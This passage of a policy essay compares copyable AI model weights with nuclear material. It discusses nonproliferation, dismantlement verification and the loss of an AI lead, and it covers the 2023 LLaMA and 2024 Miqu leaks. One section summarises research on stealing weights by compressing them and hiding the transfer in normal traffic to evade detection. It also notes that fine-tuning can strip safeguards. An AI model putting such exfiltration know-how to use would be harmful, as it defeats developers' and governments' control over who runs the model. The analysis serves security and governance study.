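# Copyable Model Weights: What Theft and Leaks Mean for Nonproliferation, Dismantlement and a Lead in AI

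## Model weights, nuclear weapons and the argument that links them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The developer stores them as a file, and anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the developer cannot discover the theft by looking for something missing, as a state can by counting its nuclear warheads. A stolen warhead is also a single object that the state might recover, but a thief can copy stolen weights any number of times and pass them on, and the developer has no way to get the copies back.

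The contrast between model weights and nuclear weapons matters because much of the thinking about how to govern AI borrows from the nuclear age. For some eighty years, governments have tried to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and in a few cases have persuaded states to give them up, largely by controlling physical things. It is unclear how much of that experience applies to a file. Some writers on AI policy have drawn strong conclusions from the difference, about both arms control and the value of a lead in AI, and those conclusions depend on more than the ease of copying files.

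### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading models are neural networks, made up of layers of small processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, that pass signals to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. To set the weights, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the mistake smaller next time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that the main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A further stage, post-training, refines the result, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions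 of dollars.

Inference is the use of the finished model. The chips run a request through weights that no longer change and produce an answer. Training and inference both need compute, the field's word for processing capacity, but Sastry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that running a model takes much less of it than training one. Newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more compute at inference than older ones did. The compute gap between training and inference is a large part of what makes the weights worth stealing, since whoever obtains them skips the training.

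The developer ordinarily decides who gets the file. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs, and users send requests over the internet through a chat page or a programming interface. The company can monitor requests, block some of them, and switch the service off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, and users run it on their own machines and can alter it. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, lists Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that have published weights, though not always those of their most advanced models. Theft and leaks take the decision away from the developer. A thief may keep the weights secret, while a leak makes them public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023.

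### What a nuclear weapon needs

A nuclear weapon needs a design, fissile material and a good deal of engineering. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), recalls that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood before their first test in July 1945 that keeping the design secret would not stop other countries for long. The physics was becoming common knowledge, and a determined state could work out the precision machining and the explosives for itself.

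Fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, is the harder part, and no one can build a nuclear weapon without it. A state gets it by concentrating the right isotope of uranium, usually in centrifuges, or by extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both routes require industrial facilities that are difficult to build and not easy to hide. Sastry and colleagues, drawing on studies of past weapons programmes, write that access to design information has often not been enough to produce a bomb.

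Nonproliferation, the effort to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more holders, has therefore concentrated on the material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons can account for their uranium and plutonium, and exporting countries restrict sales of the equipment used to produce them. Panda describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the basis for these inspections, as a bargain. States without the bomb promise never to seek it and accept inspection. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear-armed states to work toward disarmament. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Scarce material only partly explains that low number. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the great majority of governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks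 and decided against the bomb.

In rollback, a state gives up nuclear weapons, or a weapons programme, that it already has, and its neighbours will usually want proof. Verified dismantlement is destruction that outsiders can check. The difficult part is checking completeness, which means that the state has declared everything it held. Inspectors can watch technicians take a warhead apart and still not know whether another one is in an undeclared tunnel.

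### The argument from copying

People seldom write this argument out in full. It turns up in pieces, in passages about computer security or treaties or competition with China. Assembled, it starts from these premises:

1. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost.
2. Nobody can recall the copies.
3. Having the file gives the holder the model's capability.

And it arrives at these conclusions:

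- (A) Controls built for physical material fail when states apply them to weights.
- (B) Outsiders cannot verify that a state has dismantled a model.
- (C) A lead in AI, meaning the time by which one developer or state is ahead of the next, lasts only as long as the leader's weights are secure.

Model weights are easy to copy, largely because they are files. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that once a developer deliberately publishes a model, nobody can take it back, and users can get round its built-in safeguards, for example by fine-tuning, which is a modest amount of further training. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the point about recall to any weights that become public and could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. It calls such weights "irreversibly proliferated", a phrase it also uses for a bioweapon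 recipe in general circulation. It adds that anyone who has the weights can use and modify the AI without its developer's oversight, which includes removing the safeguards and making the model better at harmful tasks.

The argument from these premises to the failure of physical controls (A) depends on scarcity. A kilogram of plutonium can be in only one country's store at a time, making more requires a plant, and a missing kilogram shows up in the accounts. Controls on fissile material depend on these properties, and a file has none of them. The same problem affects controls on chips, which many people regard as AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. Limiting the supply of chips limits who can train a powerful model. But Sastry and colleagues expect that if the weights become public, a person with only moderate expertise in machine learning could bypass the large amount of compute that training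 requires. They favour controls on chips, but they say that the release of weights has "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation".

The conclusion about dismantlement (B) requires less. It depends mainly on weights being easy to copy and on the assumption that a hidden copy remains useful to the state that kept it. Suppose a state agrees to delete a dangerous model and invites inspectors to watch. The inspectors see a real deletion, but they can't tell from it whether there is a second copy on a drive somewhere else. This is the old problem of completeness, applied to an item far smaller and easier to duplicate than a warhead. The problem would arise even if the state had never lost control of a copy, so the conclusion barely depends on the impossibility of recalling weights from thieves or the public.

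The conclusion about a lead (C) depends mostly on the same assumption, that the file brings the capability with it. Suppose a developer is two years ahead of its nearest rival. If the rival steals the weights and can do everything with them that the owner can, the developer loses its lead on the day of the theft, even if the rival keeps its copy secret. The conclusion matters most to people who hold that a state should reach advanced AI first because being ahead brings safety or power (the race-to-lead argument), since they are asking their government to spend a great deal on a lead that theft might erase.

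### Who makes the comparison, and who thinks it misleads

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are now common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for an international AI body. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, recently called for an AI equivalent of the NPT. Much of this discussion is about institutions and arms races, and it only occasionally addresses the theft of model weights.

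Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the argument most bluntly in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner writes that a model is just a large file of numbers on a server, and that an adversary who steals it has matched the owner's trillions of dollars and decades of work. He compares this to Nazi Germany getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. He worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because the thief could then automate its own research and any American lead would vanish. He proposes protecting models with the kind of security that governments give to their most important defence secrets.

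Hendrycks and colleagues also draw on the nuclear precedent but reach a different conclusion. They want states to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, tracking where each one goes, and to guard weights like other sensitive weapons information. But they consider it implausible that American companies could keep their weights from the most capable states, and think trying to do so would be harmful, partly because it would drive away foreign researchers. They aim to keep dangerous weights from terrorists. They say a superpower should compete in other areas, such as making chips, instead of trying to be the only state with capable AI. Another such proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), likens training a model to enriching uranium because each depends on an input that is hard to produce and that regulators might therefore control.

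The best-known essay doubting the comparison is Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They grant the comparison one strength, which is that both technologies need finite physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a large model needs advanced chips, and few actors have enough of either. By their figures, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute.

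Klyman and Piliero think the important similarities end there. Nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between civil and military use, since a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas a model that helps chemists design drugs may also help someone design a nerve agent. AI development is also spread across private firms, which built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Reactors, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border, but once a developer has openly released a model, they write, very little can prevent its spread, and removing its guardrails by fine-tuning is easy and cheap. They would keep some control over compute, and so over who can build the most advanced models. Beyond that, they want governments to agree on rules for how states behave, as the United States and the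 Soviet Union did for warships at sea, and to require companies to assess the risks of their models before deployment.

Both sides of this dispute hold that models spread easily and that nobody can stop them once they are out. Klyman and Piliero offer this as a reason to stop basing AI policy on nuclear policy, while Aschenbrenner takes it as a reason to guard the weights like warheads. They disagree mostly about what follows from the shared premise, and perhaps about how well security measures can protect the weights.

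Other critics question different parts of the analogy. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, had already complained that the nuclear parallel was distorting the debate on regulation. Panda doubts that compute can stand in for fissile material. The IAEA can define a significant quantity of uranium or plutonium largely from physics, but nobody can name a comparable amount of compute, because data, training methods and system design also matter. In February 2026, the roundtable of more than 60 specialists for which Panda wrote often heard such comparisons, and the Federation of American Scientists summed up its view of the analogy as "informative and incomplete".

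Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the value of a nuclear weapon is close to all or nothing, so even the oldest and crudest bomb changes a state's position in the world. The value of AI, they argue, varies with how well the system performs. If they are right, a warhead stolen today would still be formidable in ten years, while a model stolen today would lose much of its value once better ones appeared.

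## How weights are copied, and why theft can leave no trace

The argument from copying starts with the premise that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. The copy is also identical to the original, and the owner's file stays where it was, unchanged. Copyability here means all three properties, and it helps to distinguish them because other things that states guard have only some of them.

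The hundredth copy of a model's weights contains the same numbers as the first and runs just as well. A terabyte (a trillion bytes) fits on a pocket-sized drive that costs less than a laptop. Copying leaves the owner's file intact because it only reads the file, which the developer's own machines do all the time. A company with millions of users loads the same weights onto many servers, often in several data centres, so even before any theft there is no single original.

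| Item | Is a second one identical? | What does a second one take? | Does theft leave a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | Nearly, if a factory builds it to the same design | Fissile material and a weapons plant | Yes |
| Kilogram of plutonium | Yes, for practical purposes, if the grade is the same | A reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium | Yes |
| Paper blueprint | It carries the same information, if the copy is legible | A few minutes with a camera | No |
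| Weights file | Yes, digit for digit | Storage space and time | No |

The blueprint is the closest comparison to the weights, and nuclear states have had to protect such documents from the beginning. The weapons programme at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, has accumulated millions of documents. In its magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes the records of the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, where workers made thousands of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and wrote down every process in detail. Someone could copy all of those records without removing a page, but would still need plutonium and would have to make the pit. AI is unusual because the finished model itself can be copied, whereas in a weapons programme only the instructions can.

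### The size of the file

Weights are in one way harder to steal than a blueprint, because the file is so large. Its size is the number of parameters (the numbers the model has learned) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly use two bytes per parameter, or one if they round more coarsely. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte.

A byte is eight bits, so a one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send it. At 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, it takes a little over nine days.

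| Model | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 19 days |
| 1.8 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 3.6 terabytes | 8 hours | 33 days |

Data centres have connections much faster than either of these, and a thief who could use one freely would finish within hours. But a transfer that large is conspicuous, because the servers that run a hosted model only take in requests and send out answers, and text answers are tiny. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that the average user of a text service receives about ten pages a day, or 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 100 million users together receive 3 terabytes a day. The model in the last row of the table,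 which Brown and colleagues use as a stand-in for OpenAI's GPT-4, is bigger than that, so sending it out in one day would more than double the service's outgoing traffic.

So a careful thief has to go slowly, and every extra day gives the developer another chance to notice. Stopping the transfer partway also helps the developer a lot. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, whereas half of a stock of plutonium is still valuable on its own.

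The size of the weights protects them only against theft over a network. An employee or contractor who can reach the machines and attach a portable drive could copy a terabyte in well under an hour. Size also does not protect algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that people could pass on many of the key ones in a short conversation.

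The premise about copying therefore holds for anyone who already has the file on a machine they control. Copying is still easy for an outsider, but breaking in and then getting several terabytes out unnoticed is hard.

### How much compression helps a thief

A thief could cut the transfer time by shrinking the file first. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, and earlier research had compressed them up to about fourfold while keeping most of their quality. A company serving customers can't go much further, because the compressed model has to answer quickly and well. A thief can put up with far more inconvenience, and Brown and colleagues set out to measure how much more compression that would allow.

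Their clearest result comes from a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it about 16-fold, by their own count, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. (Guessing would score about 25%.) If a two-terabyte model shrank as well as that, sending it at 10 megabits per second would take 28 hours instead of 19 days. The thief's copy would no longer be exact, though, and would lose some of the model's quality.

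Brown and colleagues estimate that compression of this kind could cut the time needed to steal the 1.8-trillion-parameter model over a network from months to days. They assume 32-fold compression, twice as much as was applied to the small model with so little loss. The time also depends heavily on what the service normally sends out, because the thief has to hide the weights in that traffic. Under their assumptions most favorable to the thief, stealing the model from a service that produces text and images would take about 118 days uncompressed and under four days compressed. For a service that produces only text, it would take more than 16 years uncompressed and about six months compressed.

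The evidence for such extreme compression is thin. At the level closest to 32-fold that Brown and colleagues tested, the small model's accuracy fell to 48.4%. A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% under strong compression, but they put much less effort into restoring it afterwards, so the two results aren't fully comparable. They saw signs that larger models compress better. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the compressed numbers stayed very close to the originals even at extreme levels. But they did not fully test what that model could still do, and it is a small fraction of the size of the model in their estimate.

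They also simplify the theft. They assume an intruder who is already inside the server and can read the weights, which leaves out the difficulty of breaking in. They treat the daily chance of discovery as fixed, though moving more data would probably raise it. They also leave out the computing that the thief would have to do on the victim's machines to shrink the file, which the developer might notice. The experiments still give good reason to think that a big file is weaker protection than its raw size suggests, but nobody has shown publicly how much weaker it is for a frontier model.

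### Weights in a briefcase

Model weights can also be carried by hand. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), an OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed security, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Only Vox's account mentions the briefcases. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet, which is presumably why the weights were not sent over it. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado, which was by then on a classified network. OpenAI describes the installation as a shared resource for the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

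During that journey, the weights were about as similar to a warhead as a file can be. They were in a known place, and anyone who wanted that copy had to take it from armed guards. If a robber had grabbed a briefcase, OpenAI would have known within minutes.

But OpenAI still had its own copies of the weights after handing them over. It was using those copies to serve ordinary customers at the time, and the guards could not protect them. Unlike a warhead, which sits in one place, a model is only as safe as the least protected place that holds a copy, and every delivery adds a place. A thief with enough time alone with the drives, and a way to read them, could also have copied the contents and put the briefcase back.

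Keeping a file off the network restores some of the protection that physical objects have, because a spy on another continent can't reach it. A Los Alamos official showed the Vox reporter shelves of magnetic tape holding nuclear data too sensitive to keep on an accessible network. Offline storage is less convenient, though, and a company that sells answers over the internet to millions of people can't keep every copy of its model offline.

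### Theft that nobody notices

Because a copied file does not go missing, a developer has to learn of a theft in some other way. It might detect the copying in its file access records or in unusual traffic. It might discover a stolen copy after the thief publishes it or sells access to it. Or someone might tell the developer, such as a defector or a friendly intelligence service.

All of these can fail, and a capable thief will try to defeat them. An intruder with enough control over a server may be able to alter its records. Even unaltered records are hard to interpret if the developer's own systems load the weights many times a day. If a government runs a stolen model only on its own closed network, for its own analysts, outsiders have nothing to examine. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in the weights that could show where and when a thief took them, but the developer needs the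 stolen copy to look for the mark.

Security researchers use the term "advanced persistent threat" for skilled attackers, often working for a state, who stay inside a network for a long time and take data out gradually. Brown and colleagues assume that the developer has a 0.1% chance of catching such an intruder on any given day. On that assumption, the 118-day theft of uncompressed weights has only an 11% chance of being discovered, and the faster theft of compressed weights has less than a 0.5% chance. If the daily chance were 1%, those figures would be 69% and about 4%. The 0.1% is a guess, as they more or less concede when they call the value highly situational. The slow theft would usually succeed at 0.1% and usually fail at 1%, while the fast one would nearly always succeed at either rate.

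Real espionage gives some idea of how long discovery can take. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that state hackers and others find dozens of previously unknown software flaws every year, and that these flaws take seven years on average to come to light. He also cites a man arrested by American authorities in early 2024 over the theft of AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023. That case involved code, and the flaws only give hackers a way in, so we can't infer from either how often anyone steals weights. Known cases can't settle that question because they exclude thefts that stay secret.

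This makes almost any claim of theft hard to disprove. *Situational Awareness* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumes that China has fully penetrated every American AI lab and downloads all their research and code each night. He gives no evidence of the downloads. Yet a lab could not refute him by checking that its files were still on its servers, because copying would leave them there.

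A developer that discovers a theft has fewer remedies than most victims of hacking. Changing a stolen password makes the stolen one useless, but nothing a developer does to its own copy of a model will disable the thief's copy. Knowing about the theft still helps. The developer can find and fix the security flaw before the thief returns for the next model. It can also warn the government, and anyone whose plans depend on keeping the model from certain groups, that someone can now run the model without the developer's safeguards. If investigators can identify the thief, a government can bring charges, impose sanctions or retaliate, and the prospect of such a response may deter the next attempt.

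A victim that doesn't know about the theft can't respond to it. It leaves the vulnerability open, so the thief may steal each new model as it appears. It also keeps planning as though it alone had the model, and may release a product, sign an agreement or proceed more slowly and carefully because it believes it still has an advantage.

A government that wrongly believes a rival has stolen its best model may drop safety precautions to stay ahead, or retaliate. If the accused state tried to clear itself, it would run into the problem of completeness, because it would have to show that it had no hidden copy anywhere.

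## The LLaMA leak of 2023

A public leak is easier to study than a secret theft, because anyone can see that it happened and follow what people do with the weights. The best-known case began on 24 February 2023, when Meta announced its LLaMA family of language models and invited researchers to apply for the weights. A week later, the weights had leaked and anyone could download them. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

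### How the weights got out

LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta published the code for running the models but required people to apply for the weights. It said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would decide case by case among academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. It wanted to prevent misuse while helping researchers who could not afford to train such models. Successful applicants downloaded the files to their own machines, so Meta relied on them to keep to its terms.

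The models were strong for their size. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. The largest version roughly matched the best models that Google and DeepMind had described, though it trailed them by a few percent on a broad test of knowledge. Training it took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. All four models were "raw", meaning that they had been trained to continue a piece of text but not to follow instructions.

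On 3 March, a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to a torrent (a download shared among its users) containing the weights. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, which Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes as a joke mocking the application process. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched.

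Meta would not tell The Verge how the leak began, but it acknowledged that some people had tried to "circumvent the approval process". That wording suggests that somebody got the files through the application system, honestly or otherwise, and passed them on, rather than breaking in. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped to distribute the weights and who posts on GitHub as shawwn (2023), had not needed the torrent. He told The Verge that his copy came from Facebook.

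### Why the takedowns failed

Meta resorted to copyright law. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to remove copies of the weights, and the site did so. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users against uploading more. Two weeks later, a firm acting for Meta complained to GitHub about llama-dl, a short program under Presser's account that downloaded the weights from another server. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) names only that project, but other users had already copied it, and GitHub applied the complaint to a network of 403 copies. None of those copies needed to contain any weights, because the program downloaded them.

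Both companies complied quickly, but the weights kept spreading. A takedown notice works when someone who controls the copy receives it and obeys, and no one has that control over a torrent. BitTorrent splits a file into small pieces, and each person who downloads the pieces also sends them to others. No central server has to hold the file, which stays available as long as the people connected have all the pieces between them. The software also checks every piece against a digital fingerprint, so copies don't deteriorate as they spread. A newcomer needs only a line of text to join, and people can paste that line anywhere. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that within days several different torrents were in circulation.

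To get the weights back, Meta would have had to identify every downloader in every country, persuade or sue each one, and then take their word that they had deleted the file. It was also unclear whether copyright covers model weights, since an algorithm sets their values.

File size gives a frontier model some protection, but it gave LLaMA very little. All four models together came to about 235 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The table gives download times for an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second.

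| Model | File size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 13 gigabytes | 18 minutes |
| LLaMA 13B | 26 gigabytes | 35 minutes |
| LLaMA 33B | 65 gigabytes | 1.4 hours |
| LLaMA 65B | 130 gigabytes | 2.9 hours |

The takedowns did have some effect. Large platforms would not knowingly host the weights, and a company could not build a product on them without legal risk. But an individual working at home faced little risk of legal action from Meta.

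### What people built in March 2023

Hardware seemed likely to limit the damage. Stella Biderman, who directed the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the machines needed to run the largest LLaMA model. That obstacle lasted about a week for the smaller models. On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on a laptop. Gerganov wrote, in a note Willison later quoted, that the program "was hacked in an evening".

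The program stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter model from 13 gigabytes to 4. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Simon Willison (2023) described running that model on a laptop the same night and the 13-billion-parameter one the next morning. Within two more days, hobbyists had the smallest model working on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny low-cost computer that took ten seconds to produce each word or part of a word. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison (2023) cautioned that nobody had yet robustly compared the shrunken model with the full one.

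The raw models still followed instructions badly. On 13 March a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that followed them much better. The team used one of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 examples of instructions with suitable answers, for less than $500 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). Fine-tuning LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times. However, the judges were the five student authors, and the team found that Alpaca made things up more often than OpenAI's model.

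Vicuna followed on 30 March. A group from several universities spent around $300 fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that the model's total score on 80 questions, graded by GPT-4, was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

The scores are shaky, but the computing figures show how much training the weights saved. According to LMSYS, Meta had used 82,000 chip-hours to train the 7-billion-parameter model and 135,000 to train the 13-billion-parameter one. Alpaca needed 24 more chip-hours and Vicuna about 190, so each team did less than 0.2% as much computing as Meta had already done. This supports the idea that whoever has the file can skip most of the work. Both teams also relied on distillation, teaching LLaMA to converse by training it on text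 from OpenAI's models, and they would have needed that text however they had obtained the weights.

### How much depended on the leak

Much of this could have happened without the 4chan post. Alpaca and Vicuna came from university researchers, the kind of people Meta was approving for access. Taori and colleagues thanked Meta for its models and asked it for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights, but they published their data and method, so anyone with LLaMA and about $100 could repeat the fine-tuning. An approved researcher could also have written llama.cpp, which contains no weights.

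The leak let more people work with LLaMA. Without it, llama.cpp would have been useful only to people Meta had approved, and hobbyists could not have tried out each new idea within days of its appearance. A Google researcher made this case in an internal memo that also leaked. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis disagreed with the memo but published it in May 2023 as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In it, the researcher credits the leak with a burst of outside innovation, much of it from ordinary people, and fears that Google can't keep up. The researcher also names Meta as the one clear winner, because developers all over the world were improving its technology for free.

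The same memo contains evidence that the leak mattered less over time. By 28 March, the chip company Cerebras had trained a set of open models from scratch, so developers no longer depended on LLaMA. Meta had also published its training method and used only public data, which made LLaMA easier for anyone with enough chips to imitate.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the senators who led a subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected the weights so lightly that it should have expected them to spread. They acknowledged that open models help research and competition, but complained that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk before release (Office of Senator Josh Hawley,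 *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They also noted that LLaMA, when asked, wrote a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused the same request.

They asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. The questions included how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered hosting LLaMA for them instead of giving them the weights. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the letter, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an approach based on open science.

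On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 with its weights, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. Biderman had worried in March that the leak would make companies less willing to share models with researchers. Meta did the opposite, although it is hard to know how much the leak influenced its decision. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) noted that the company had already said in March that it would not give up open research. After July, people who wanted a capable Meta model had less reason to look for the leaked one.

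### Predicted and documented harm

Several specialists expected the leak to cause trouble quickly. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to prepare for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Willison's list of likely abuses included automated romance scams, disinformation and radicalisation. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now in the worst position, still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who went looking for it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study exaggerated claims about AI, were more doubtful. They wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time, but there didn't seem to be any documented cases.

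Three months later, the senators had little to add. They mentioned that someone had used LLaMA to create profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and they mentioned Alpaca's public demonstration. The Stanford team had closed the demonstration on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). Another early case was BasedGPT, a LLaMA chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. Its creator said that the weights came from a legitimate download, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, so the application process would not have prevented it.

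The early record seems to support Kapoor and Narayanan more than Ladish, but it covers only a few months, and misuse of this kind is hard to trace. A fraudulent email doesn't reveal which model wrote it. Criminals could also use other models, including ChatGPT, which the senators said people had already misused for phishing and fraud. So the small number of documented cases is weak evidence that the leak did no harm, and even a sharp rise in spam would not have shown that LLaMA was to blame.

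### The Miqu leak and the limits of both cases

The next well-known leak followed much the same course. Around 28 January 2024, a user calling themselves "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar model with 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face (Gao, 2024, *Where does Miqu come from?*). Users guessed that it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. It was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. In early tests by users, it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model on most measures, according to The Decoder.

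As with LLaMA, the weights seem to have leaked through someone the developer had trusted with them. Mistral had taken two precautions that Meta apparently had not. It had compressed the version that leaked, so the public did not get the exact original, and watermarked it, which may have helped Mistral work out whose copy it was. Neither precaution allowed Mistral to undo the leak. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user remarked that trying to do so was like trying to forget a spoiler, and that Mistral did not seem to care.

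Both cases support the premise that nobody can recall public copies. Meta had lawyers, a plausible legal claim and the cooperation of the main hosting sites, and it acted within three days of the 4chan post, but it had no way to delete files from strangers' hard drives. A larger model would spread more slowly and fewer people could run it, but its developer would be no better able to recall the copies.

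The cases are much weaker evidence about the theft of a frontier model. LLaMA was a modest system even when it leaked in March 2023. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 on 14 March, and Meta had no commanding lead to lose. Meta and Mistral had also given the weights to outsiders, so neither leak shows how well a developer can guard weights it keeps to itself. The leakers wanted the weights to be public, whereas a state that stole a model would probably keep its copy secret.

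## What can and cannot be undone after a release or leak

The argument from copying assumes that nobody can recall copies of a model's weights. Meta's failure to recall LLaMA supports this for weights that reach the public. More can be done if the weights stay on the developer's servers, or if they end up with one foreign government that tells nobody. The table compares four situations. A holder is any person or organisation with a working copy of the weights.

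| Situation | Who can stop further use? | How fast? | Can anyone still limit the number of holders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer, or a government that gives it orders | Hours | Yes, because only the developer and its partners have the file |
| Deliberate open release | Nobody completely, though websites and cloud companies can refuse to carry the model | Days for the main sites, never for private copies | No |
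| Public leak | Nobody completely, though the developer may have a legal claim against sites that carry the file | Days for the main sites, never for private copies | Only in the short time before strangers download it |
| Secret theft by one state | The thief | Whenever the thief chooses | Yes, for as long as the thief guards its copy |

### Hosted access and the withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

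Three days later, the US government issued Anthropic a directive under its export-control powers. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both versions for everyone.

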